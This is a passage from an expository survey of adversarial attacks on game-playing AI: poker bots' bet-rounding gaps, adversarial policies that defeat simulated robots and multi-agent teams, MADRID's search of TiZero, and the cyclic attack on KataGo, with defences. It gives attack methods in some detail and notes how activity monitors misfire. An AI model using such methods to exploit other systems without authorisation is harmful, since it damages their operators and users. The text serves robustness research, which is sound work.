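2. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with those cards, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the program raises with aces nine times in ten but with a weak pair only one time in ten, a raise makes aces nine times as likely relative to that pair as before.
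3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning, w, if both players stop betting and the remaining public cards appear. A call is worth w × pot − (1 − w) × the chips needed to call.
4. For each bet it might make, it calculates the chance that the program folds, and its chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. From these it works out the average gain.
5. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

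In an invented example, the pot is 100, nobody has bet in this round, and local best response has a 40 percent chance of winning. Checking is worth 40. If local best response bets 100, the program folds half the time, and the chance of winning against the remaining hands is only 30 percent. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100), or 45, so betting is better even though local best response will usually lose if the program calls.

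The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older programs from Alberta. All four lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, the average of the two forced bets. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its designers could not support the evaluation before the paper's deadline.

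A program's results against its rivals were therefore a poor guide to how badly it could lose. Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the competition but was the less exploitable of the two. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. A player who almost always plays rock will tie on average with one who chooses at random, but an opponent who notices the habit can beat that player nearly every time.

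These losses overstate the danger from human opponents. Local best response uses the program's exact probability of taking each action with each possible pair of cards, which a human opponent never sees. The professionals won 0.09 big blinds per hand against Claudico, which was not in this test, so human opponents may win much less than local best response does.

### Card groups and missing bets

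Lisý and Bowling also separated the two sources of error by restricting the bets that local best response could make. The table shows local best response's winnings in big blinds per hand, with losses as negative numbers. The program in the last column did not group cards, but listed only two bets, a pot-sized bet and all-in.

| Actions open to local best response | Hyperborean 2014 (Alberta) | Slumbot | Act1 | No card grouping |
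|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in, in the last two rounds | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| Also bet any of 56 sizes, in the last two rounds | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

Most of the losses in the first three columns appear as soon as local best response can bet the pot or all-in. Competition programs almost always list those two sizes, so they do not need to round them, and the losses must come from grouping cards. Allowing 56 bet sizes increased Act1's losses but not Slumbot's. Local best response gained nothing against Hyperborean 2014 by adding bets outside that program's list.

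But the last column shows that a program with a very short list of bet sizes can lose a lot by rounding. With no card grouping, the program was safe from local best response as long as that opponent kept to listed bets. When local best response could use other sizes, the program lost 2.4 big blinds per hand. Choosing at random between the two nearest sizes, as Claudico did, reduced the loss only to about 2. This program had a smaller starting stack, so its numbers are not strictly comparable with the others. Treating every hand of cards separately takes so much memory that it leaves room for only a few bet sizes, so improving one region makes another worse, as in the effort-allocation model.

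Local best response also did far better when it waited to bet. It won 4.68 big blinds per hand from Hyperborean 2014 when it only checked or called for the first two rounds, but only 0.57 when it used all 56 bet sizes from the first round. Early bets made Hyperborean fold before it had much to lose, while waiting kept it in the hand until later rounds, when the pot was larger. Lisý and Bowling chose this timing themselves because their algorithm looks only one action ahead and could not have planned it.

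### Solving the game again after an unlisted bet

Treating a bet of 101 chips as 100 does little harm, but the best reply to a bet of 150 may differ considerably from the best replies to 100 and 200. Listing more bet sizes reduces the error but makes the simplified game much larger. Brown and Sandholm's program instead computed a reply to the exact amount only after an opponent made an unlisted bet.

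Libratus used its precomputed strategy, called the *blueprint*, in the early rounds. From the third round at the latest, it built a new game from the rest of the current hand, using the real pot and the opponent's actual bet, without grouping cards. It solved this game during play and re-solved it each time the opponent bet.

Part of a poker hand is hard to solve on its own because the best strategy after a large bet depends on which cards the opponent would bet that way, and therefore on how the opponent plays in situations that never arose. Claudico had already solved the final round during play, using the correct pot size, but it assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy until then, which an opponent could exploit by playing differently. In tests on scaled-down poker, Brown and Sandholm found that this method reduced exploitability from 91 to about 6 thousandths of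 a big blind per hand in one game, but raised it from 41 to 397 in another.

Libratus relied mainly on a safer method. It solved a game in which the opponent could hold any private cards and, with each possible hand, could either play on or take the payoff that the blueprint estimated for that hand. After an unlisted bet, that payoff was what the opponent could have earned with the best listed bet. Libratus searched for a strategy that made playing on no better for the opponent than taking the payoff. If it found one, the opponent gained nothing by betting an unlisted amount.

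The protection depends on the estimates. Brown and Sandholm proved, for one version of the method, that if the estimated payoffs are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that differs from the blueprint only in the parts being solved. In the two scaled-down games above, the safer method reduced exploitability to 23 and 10. It did not always beat the riskier one, but it improved on the blueprint in every game they tried. (Libratus still used the riskier method once in each hand, on first reaching the third round, because it often works well and needs less preparation.)

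A direct test of unlisted bets used another small game, where players could choose from three bet sizes but the program's list had only two. An ideal opponent could win 1.465 big blinds per hand when the program rounded bets, but only 0.119 when it used the safer method.

### New bet sizes every night

Libratus still rounded bets in most situations in the first two rounds, where so much of the hand remained that solving it during play would have required heavy card grouping. The designers reduced the error by listing many bet sizes for those rounds. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*, they listed more sizes for the opponent than for the program, so the extra accuracy applied to bets the program did not choose.

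Libratus still rounded some bets. Brown told the magazine Card Player that it would round an opening bet of 2.75 times the big blind, for example, to 3. Each night the program therefore ranked its opponents' first-round bet sizes by how often they had used each one and how far it was from a listed size. It chose three to work on, about as many as the supercomputer could handle in a day, and added those with a good enough solution by morning.

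The designers thus let their opponents find the gaps that mattered, much as adversarial training uses known attacks. For each new bet size, Libratus computed a near-equilibrium reply that would also work against other players, rather than learning to exploit these particular opponents.

Libratus played 120,000 hands against Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay over 20 days in January 2017. At night, the professionals searched the day's hands for weaknesses. After six days they were only about 50,000 chips behind. They then tried reraising almost every hand, using a particular bet size that Les said they had reason to think would work, according to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). They lost heavily, partly through bad luck.

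The professionals also began to play more aggressively early in the hand. Sandholm explained that they wanted to avoid the later rounds, which Libratus solved as it played, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If so, they were steering the program towards the part of the game where it still rounded bets. Kim said they were "one step behind Libratus every day", Aupperlee reported in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (2017). Each weakness they thought they had found either did not exist or had been repaired by the next day.

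Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 0.147 big blinds per hand, and beat each of the four players individually. The match cannot show how much the nightly additions contributed, because Libratus never played these opponents without them. Sandholm told Fortune (2017) that the new algorithms in all three parts of the program were necessary. The clearest evidence is for solving later rounds during play. Against Baby Tartanian8, the version that did this won by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths, which was within the margin of error.

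### DeepStack and cheaper successors

DeepStack, from a team led by researchers at the University of Alberta, did not round bets. From the first round on, it solved the game again at every decision, using the actual pot and bets. To limit the computation in the first two rounds, it looked ahead only to the end of the current round and used a neural network to estimate how the rest of the hand would turn out.

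That network is a value estimate and could have had neglected regions of its own. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on millions of randomly generated situations, which they designed to cover whatever the solver might encounter and not just what good players would produce. They also proved a limit on the damage from its errors. If the network's error is below ε and the solver runs for T rounds of calculation, exploitability is below

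k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More computing shrinks the second term but not the first, so a bad estimate stays bad however long the solver runs. The guarantee does not strictly cover DeepStack as it played, because to save time the program considered only a few bet sizes when looking ahead.

Local best response had won more than 3 big blinds per hand from the older programs, but it lost at least 0.35 per hand to DeepStack in every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. One of those settings targeted the second round, where DeepStack relied most on its network. This is strong evidence that the repair removed the weaknesses local best response could find, though a method that looks further ahead might have found others. DeepStack also beat a group of 33 professionals by 0.49 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands, but Brown and Sandholm point out that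 these players were not specialists in the two-player game.

Libratus used about 25 million core hours (one processor core working for one hour), about half of them for experiments and evaluation. The nightly additions and the solving during play took about 3 million each. Training DeepStack took more than a million core hours, but the trained program ran on a single graphics card and needed about three seconds per action.

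A year later, this approach needed far less computing power. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes Modicum, a program that also solved the game again from the first round. Modicum took 700 core hours to prepare, ran on a four-core processor, and narrowly beat both Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. It was probably weaker than Libratus.

Modicum saved time by looking only a short way ahead, then letting the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. Brown and colleagues tested how many ways it needed in a shortened version of poker. The opponent bet three quarters of the pot, but the program's list of bets included only half the pot and the full pot. When the calculation gave the opponent only one way to play on, and so no chance to adapt, solving again after the bet left the program more exploitable than rounding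 the bet did. With 16 ways, it did almost as well as if the bet had been on the list.

### Why this repair suited poker

Poker programs could calculate accurate values during play because their designers knew the rules and payoffs exactly. Even in a situation nobody had prepared for, a program could work out what might happen next and how many chips each player would end up with. Only a lack of time kept it from doing this for every situation in advance, and once an opponent bet, it could concentrate on the situation that bet created. Because the bet was public, the program could also detect immediately that the amount was not on its list of bet sizes.

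The designers also benefited from working on a two-player game, where an equilibrium strategy protects against every opponent, so they did not have to guess what the professionals wanted or how they would attack. They could measure progress against a hostile opponent by computing exploitability in small games and a lower bound on it in the full game.

When a chatbot's reward model scores an unusual answer, there are no rules like poker's for calculating what people would have thought of it, and running the same model for longer produces the same score.

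## Simulated robots and teams defeated by unusual opponents

The designers of poker programs knew which bets they had left out because they had written the list of bets themselves. Nobody writes a similar list of situations for a simulated robot that learns to wrestle or guard a goal by trial and error. Its policy is a neural network that turns what the robot senses into joint movements, and it produces some movement in every situation, including those it never practised. How good that movement is depends largely on which opponents the robot met in training.

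### Why self-play leaves gaps

Many game-playing systems learn by *self-play*, in which a policy practises against itself or against earlier versions of itself and its opponent. The opponents improve as the learner does, and nobody has to design them. But they all come from the same training process, so they tend to play alike. If every rival a runner meets stands up and tries to tackle it, the runner gets no practice against one that lies down. Training is unlikely to produce such a rival, because lying down would usually lose.

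In the effort-allocation model, a designer chose how much effort to devote to each region. Self-play allocates effort automatically, according to how often the learner and its rivals lead each other into a region. The neglected region is whatever they never tried or soon gave up.

This would be harmless if self-play always reached a Nash equilibrium, because, as in poker, no opponent could exploit the policy. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points out that self-play approximates an equilibrium but does not always reach one. According to Gleave and colleagues, proofs that it reaches one assume *transitivity*, which means that policies can be ranked so that each beats all those below it. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, and in a game like that, a policy can beat all its predecessors and still lose to a strategy none of them tried.

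### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents called *adversarial policies*, each of which learns to make one particular victim fail using only moves open to any participant. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning mostly changed the victim's input directly, for example by adding noise to an image. Real attackers rarely have that access. Another driver can swerve in front of a self-driving car but cannot remove a building from its camera's image.

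The victims were the simulated robots that OpenAI researchers had released with *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Each had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. A robot sensed the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary as follows:

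1. They fixed the victim's policy, so that it no longer learned. For the adversary, the victim then became part of the environment, and the two-player game became an ordinary one-player learning problem.
2. They let the adversary play against the victim without access to the victim's network.
3. They rewarded the adversary at the end of each game if it won, and penalised it if it lost or drew.
4. They repeated this for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training. One adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

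Keeping the victim unchanged is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model once they have tested it. The table gives results against one representative victim in each game.

| Game | What the victim had to do | Games won by a normal opponent | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a goalkeeper | 80% | 93% |
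| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to a finish line | 47% | 86% |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the other wrestler falls | 71% | 63% |

The adversaries won without playing well. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a goalkeeper that drops to the ground and wiggles its legs. The striker then dances sideways, waves an arm and falls over. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker never stood up, and the runner fell without the blocker touching it.

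A sumo wrestler that lies down loses at once, so the adversary there learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, less than normal opponents did. A rule that restricted how the adversary could move therefore gave some protection. (Gleave and colleagues counted any fall as a loss, whereas the original rules called a fall without contact a draw. The victims still had good reason to stay up, because their training had punished draws as heavily as defeats.)

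Most victims could cope with an opponent that behaved strangely, provided it had not been trained to exploit their weaknesses. An opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30 to 50 percent of games as goalkeepers, presumably because the kicker often missed anyway.

There is no sign that the victims' designers knew of these gaps. Researchers knew in general that self-play might not converge, but Gleave and colleagues call this kind of attack previously unrecognised.

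### What happened when the victim could not see

Gleave and colleagues wanted to find out how a blocker lying on the ground stops a runner, so they blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value from a typical start of the game. They changed nothing else. The table shows how often the runner won.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
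|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 52% | 14% |
| Blinded | 22% | 99% |

The adversary won by arranging its body so that the sight of it made the runner move badly. It was hardly a physical obstacle, since a runner that could not see it almost always got past. The trend was similar in the other games, though less clear.

An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can ignore what does not help. The runner, however, had learned to respond to its opponent's position, which helped it against normal blockers but also gave the adversary a way to control it. The results are also not transitive: the adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blinded runner, and the blinded runner beats the adversary.

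The victims' internal activity, meaning the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, also shows that the adversaries had moved the victims *out-of-distribution*, into situations unlike those on which they had trained. Gleave and colleagues built a statistical model of a victim's activity against one normal opponent, then measured how probable its activity was against others. Activity was least probable against the adversary. Except in Sumo Humans, it was almost as probable against unfamiliar normal opponents as against the familiar one.

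But an opponent moving at random made the victim's internal activity almost as improbable as the adversary did, and it hardly ever beat the runner. Being out-of-distribution therefore cannot fully explain the defeats. More likely, the victim copes with many unfamiliar situations but fails in some, and the adversary's training found those where it fails. Gleave and colleagues suggest monitoring internal activity to detect attacks, but these results imply that a monitor would also flag many unfamiliar but harmless opponents.

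They also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim senses. The adversary won much less often in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints instead of 24. This fits the hypothesis, but four-legged robots are probably also harder to confuse into falling over.

### Retraining against the adversary

The obvious repair is adversarial training. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million timesteps against the adversary that had beaten it, and the adversary's win rate fell from 86 percent to about 11 percent. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner that spent half its retraining against the normal blocker kept more of that ability, but the blocker's win rate still rose from 48 percent to 57 percent.

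They then trained a new adversary from scratch against a retrained runner. It won 88 percent of games, slightly more than the first adversary had won against the original runner. The new adversary still lay on the ground, but it now tripped the runner instead of confusing it from a distance.

Gleave regards the retrained runner as meaningfully more robust, because the adversary had to use physical contact, as human players also do. The attack did change in this way, but it was as effective as the earlier one, and the runner still lost nearly nine games in ten. Gleave and colleagues propose many more rounds of retraining against a growing pool of opponents, but did not test how many would be enough.

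Later research has automated more of the attack. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Tian and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write the adversary's reward. In each round, GPT-4o wrote four candidate rewards, adversaries trained briefly on each, and GPT-4o picked the most successful as the starting point for the next round. The search needed only four rounds. The reward for sumo covered posture, control of the ring and unbalancing the opponent, whereas Gleave and colleagues had rewarded only the result of the match.

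Jiang and colleagues trained a program to find the moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one did the most harm. Their adversaries then practised most on those moments. Random actions at these moments raised a sumo victim's failure rate from 65 percent to 88 percent, while the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments raised it only to 68 percent. A victim can evidently play soundly most of the time and still lose because of a few decisions.

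Jiang and colleagues report that their method succeeded in 65 percent of attempts in Sumo Humans, 85 in You Shall Not Pass and 91 in Kick and Defend, compared with 37, 51 and 68 for Gleave's method. The gain is hard to judge, because Gleave and colleagues had reported 63, 86 and 93 percent for their own method, almost the same as Jiang's results. Differences in the victims or the scoring may explain the gap between the two sets of figures for Gleave's method. In three simulated motorway tasks, Jiang's method succeeded in 54 to 60 percent of attempts and Gleave's in 27 to 33.

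### One bad teammate

Robots in a team act on what their teammates do, which gives an adversary inside the team another way to mislead them. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues took control of one member and trained it to make the others fail. That member could not inspect its teammates' networks or alter what they sensed. The attack is named after *minority influence*, the social psychology term for a few people swaying a larger group.

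The adversary's reward has two parts:

total reward = r + λI

Here r is the harm to the team's task, I is the adversary's influence on its teammates' next actions, and λ sets how much influence counts. A common measure of influence is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the adversary's action reduces uncertainty about a teammate's next action:

mutual information = H(teammate's action) − H(teammate's action, given the adversary's action)

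H stands for uncertainty. Only the adversary is still learning, so the easiest way for it to shrink the last term is to adapt its actions to whatever its teammates were about to do. Its actions then predict theirs well without changing them. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the last term. They also replaced the general aim of making teammates unpredictable with the specific aim of pushing each teammate towards a chosen action. During training, a second learning program chose these actions by trial and error, looking for combinations that would make the whole team fail. When Li and colleagues restored the dropped term, the attack did worse in one task than Gleave's simpler method.

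In a StarCraft battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the adversary split its own side. Some teammates took a longer route, so the first to arrive faced the whole enemy force and died. The rest then fired at scattered targets, although they needed to concentrate on one enemy at a time. Across six StarCraft tasks and six tasks in which several agents jointly control one robot body, this attack did more harm than rival attacks in ten of the twelve.

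Li and colleagues also ran the attack on ten small physical robots whose task was to gather in one place. The adversary lured one of the nine victims away from the group, but the other eight still found each other. The victims gathered as usual under rival attacks, and the advantage over each rival was statistically significant in ten trials.

A team might also fail just because it has lost a member. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and report that making one team member act at random could greatly increase failures in their own experiments. In Li's experiments, the rival attacks controlled the same team member, so the extra harm must come from how the adversary behaved. But comparing attacks does not show how much of the total harm came from misleading the team and how much from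 leaving it a member short.

### Bystanders

Peng and colleagues left the victims' team intact and added neutral agents, which belonged to no side in the contest. A neutral agent might be another car on the same road. It has no access to the victims' reward and observes only its own surroundings.

The neutral agents therefore needed a reward based on what an outsider could observe. Peng and colleagues rewarded them when the victims were damaged or their task was delayed, since either could lead the victims to fail. The result was known only at the end of a game, so a neural network estimated how much each step had contributed to it. Training adjusted these estimates until they added up to the final result.

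| Task | Victims' win rate, no attack | Victims' win rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Three neutral cars took part in each driving task. A car can defeat another by blocking its lane, and a reward for delay encourages this. None of these experiments repeated the blinding test, so they don't show whether the victims were confused or obstructed. They do show that an adversary can succeed without competing against its victims or joining them. On a public road, a designer has little chance of making a system harder for an adversary to steer by restricting who can interact with it.

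### Defences tested in 2025

Peng and colleagues also tried three defences. One was plain retraining against the neutral agents. Another, CAMP, protects against noise in what a system senses. The third, PATROL, is a form of adversarial training for two-player contests that balances resistance to attack with ordinary performance.

| Defence and task | Win rate, no attack | Win rate, under attack |
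|---|---|---|
| One StarCraft team task, before retraining | 95% | 0% |
| The same task, after retraining | 35% | 80% |
| One soldier against one, no defence | 100% | 4% |
| One soldier against one, CAMP | 100% | 6% |
| One soldier against one, PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| One soldier against one, PATROL, after adversaries retrained | 98% | 38% |
| Intersection, no defence | 72% | 28% |
| Intersection, CAMP | 82% | 44% |

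Retraining protected the team against the attack but ruined its ordinary play, a much worse tradeoff than in the case of Gleave's runner. CAMP's failure in StarCraft is unsurprising, because the bystanders added no noise and the victims sensed their surroundings correctly but responded badly.

PATROL did best, and it only slightly reduced performance in ordinary play. Peng and colleagues conclude that existing defences fail. Their reasons are that PATROL assumes a two-sided contest against an attacker known in advance, and that its protection fell sharply once the adversaries retrained. Yet 38 percent is far above an undefended soldier's 4 percent. The retrained attack also changed the number of adversaries, so the drop does not reflect only how well they adapted.

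Training with the rational partners of Lauffer and colleagues, described with the worked model, gave protection that held up against a new attack. But this was in a two-player cooperative game where the partner must play sensibly, which a hostile bystander doesn't have to do.

### Searching for a football team's mistakes

All these attacks train an opponent, which yields one way of winning at a time. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) instead introduced MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which a strong system errs. The researchers applied it to TiZero, which plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had beaten earlier learning systems by a wide margin.

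MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It also uses 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. For each pairing of a cell and a reference policy, it keeps the starting situation in which TiZero does worst by comparison. It measures this by *regret*:

regret = V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

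V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. If a reference policy scores from some position and TiZero, playing the same side from the same position, does not, the regret is 1. MADRID repeatedly takes a stored situation, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, averages the regret over four short matches, and keeps the new situation if its regret is higher.

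From random starting positions, TiZero was stronger than the reference policies. In about 90 percent of the situations MADRID kept, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero, and in about 70 percent the weaker policy scored. TiZero passed to players who were plainly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents without tackling them, so an attacker could walk past three of them and score.

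These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Each average comes from only four matches, which involve some chance, so keeping the highest of many averages also selects for luck, as with the ten equally good options in the worked model. MADRID also sets the positions of all players on both teams except the goalkeepers, which no opponent could do during a match, and some of these positions may never arise in real play. The slow attacker is the clearest example of a weakness that an adversary could exploit, because any opponent can choose to walk.

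Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these situations to future work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a related method, MAESTRO, that uses regret during training. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learner did badly against it. The learner then practises on the worst combinations. The thesis also adapts the search for weak spots to language models, and Meta used that version to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

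### Were the victims simply weak?

A critic could say that these results reveal little about AI in general, because the victims were poor players with narrow training. Gleave and colleagues concede part of this, listing as limitations that they used a single family of games, attacked only victims trained by self-play, and studied robots whose movements very directly affect what the victim senses. They also tested few victims. The figures for You Shall Not Pass, including those from the blinding experiment, all come from one runner.

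The same runner policy that lost 86 percent of games to the adversary won 99 percent once it could no longer see the adversary, so it had the skill to run past a robot lying on the ground. A policy's average strength also gives little reassurance. Gleave told MIT Technology Review that researchers do not evaluate such policies comprehensively enough. According to the article, researchers usually train and test policies in the same environment, which hides how the policies will cope with anything new.

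The objection that these victims were trained too narrowly is largely correct, and narrow training is also why the attacks work. It is still unclear whether much more training would cover the gaps. TiZero's results suggest that 45 days of training did not, but TiZero also learned by self-play, and it is still far from expert, since it passes to offside players. None of these victims played better than the best humans, and none considered possible continuations before moving. Only attacks on a program that does both, such as the leading Go programs, can show whether that kind of strength closes the gaps.

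## Go programs that misjudge circular groups of stones

Unlike the simulated robots and teams, KataGo plays far better than any human and examines thousands of continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues attacked a June 2022 KataGo network using the approach that had worked on simulated robots. Their adversary won 97 percent of games by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe.

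### How KataGo chooses a move

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo's search relies on its network's move probabilities and value estimate. It repeats three steps, and each repetition is called a *visit*:

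1. It starts from the current position and follows a line of moves it has already examined.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the chance of winning from there.
3. It uses that estimate to update the average for every move along the line.

After a fixed number of visits, it usually plays the move it visited most. In DeepMind's program AlphaZero, whose method KataGo builds on, the search at each step follows the move with the highest value of

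average estimate + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n is the number of those visits in which the search chose this move, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search toward moves with a high P or few visits so far.

Search corrects many mistakes, because a few moves later it is often clearer who is winning. But the same network scores those later positions and can misjudge them too. If it wrongly gives every move a 99 percent chance of winning, the moves' average scores are all equal, so the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to P, the prior probability the network assigns to each move. If the only move that saves a threatened group has a P of 0.1 percent, it gets about four visits out of 4,096. Libratus could calculate what each player would win at the end of a poker hand, but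 KataGo's search mostly stops at positions whose true outcome it cannot calculate.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The adversary started as a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the adversary first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then later ones with more search.

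The first weakness it found involved passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules KataGo was set to use then count every stone on the board as alive. KataGo, playing without search, passed while a few hopeless enemy stones remained inside its territory. The adversary passed too and won, because KataGo got no points for that territory. This attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search and used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's training.

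It is debatable whether this was a real blunder. Human players would normally agree that the stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would have won. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules and lost under them. Wang and colleagues easily closed the gap by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

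They repeated the attack against the repaired program, and this time the adversary found the ring.

### A ring that looks safe

In a typical game, the adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which is usually easy. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole ring. Researchers call this the *cyclic attack*.

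For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring. The value estimate is inaccurate in the neglected region, which consists of positions with large rings.

Without search, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 games. The original version lost 973 of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced the adversary's win rate slowly. The adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 percent of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

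The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, each equal to one day on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, but a later estimate of KataGo's total lowered the share to 10 percent.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either and predicted their replies as if it were playing KataGo. These rates are low, but any wins are remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat.

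Human players did much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

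Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days on an open program, but later attackers didn't have to repeat that work. A person could learn the weakness from game records and use it against closed programs too.

### When the gap became known

KataGo appeared in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it heavily for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited its misjudgment of circular groups. KataGo's training had changed in response by mid-December 2022, so its developer, David Wu, knew of the weakness by then. At first, therefore, nobody had knowingly accepted it. Wu had reason to fix it, but he also had to protect KataGo's ordinary play, which is what its users want.

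Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-chosen positions in which the attack was already under way. As players found other kinds of ring, Wu added positions containing them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

This small change worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo lost only 118 of 2,000 games to it even without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. The adversary still used a ring, but built it in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

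### Three attempts at a stronger defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: continued training on Wu's hand-chosen positions, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different kind of network. The researchers wanted a program that avoids mistakes a human could easily correct, that takes a lot of computation to train an adversary against, and that recovers when it has more time to search.

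The table shows how new adversaries performed. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
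| Hand-chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
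| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Hand-chosen positions.** The *gift attack* was new. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but it can't, because Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

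The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more. After hearing of the attack, Wu looked at older networks and found that they also misjudged positions from these games.

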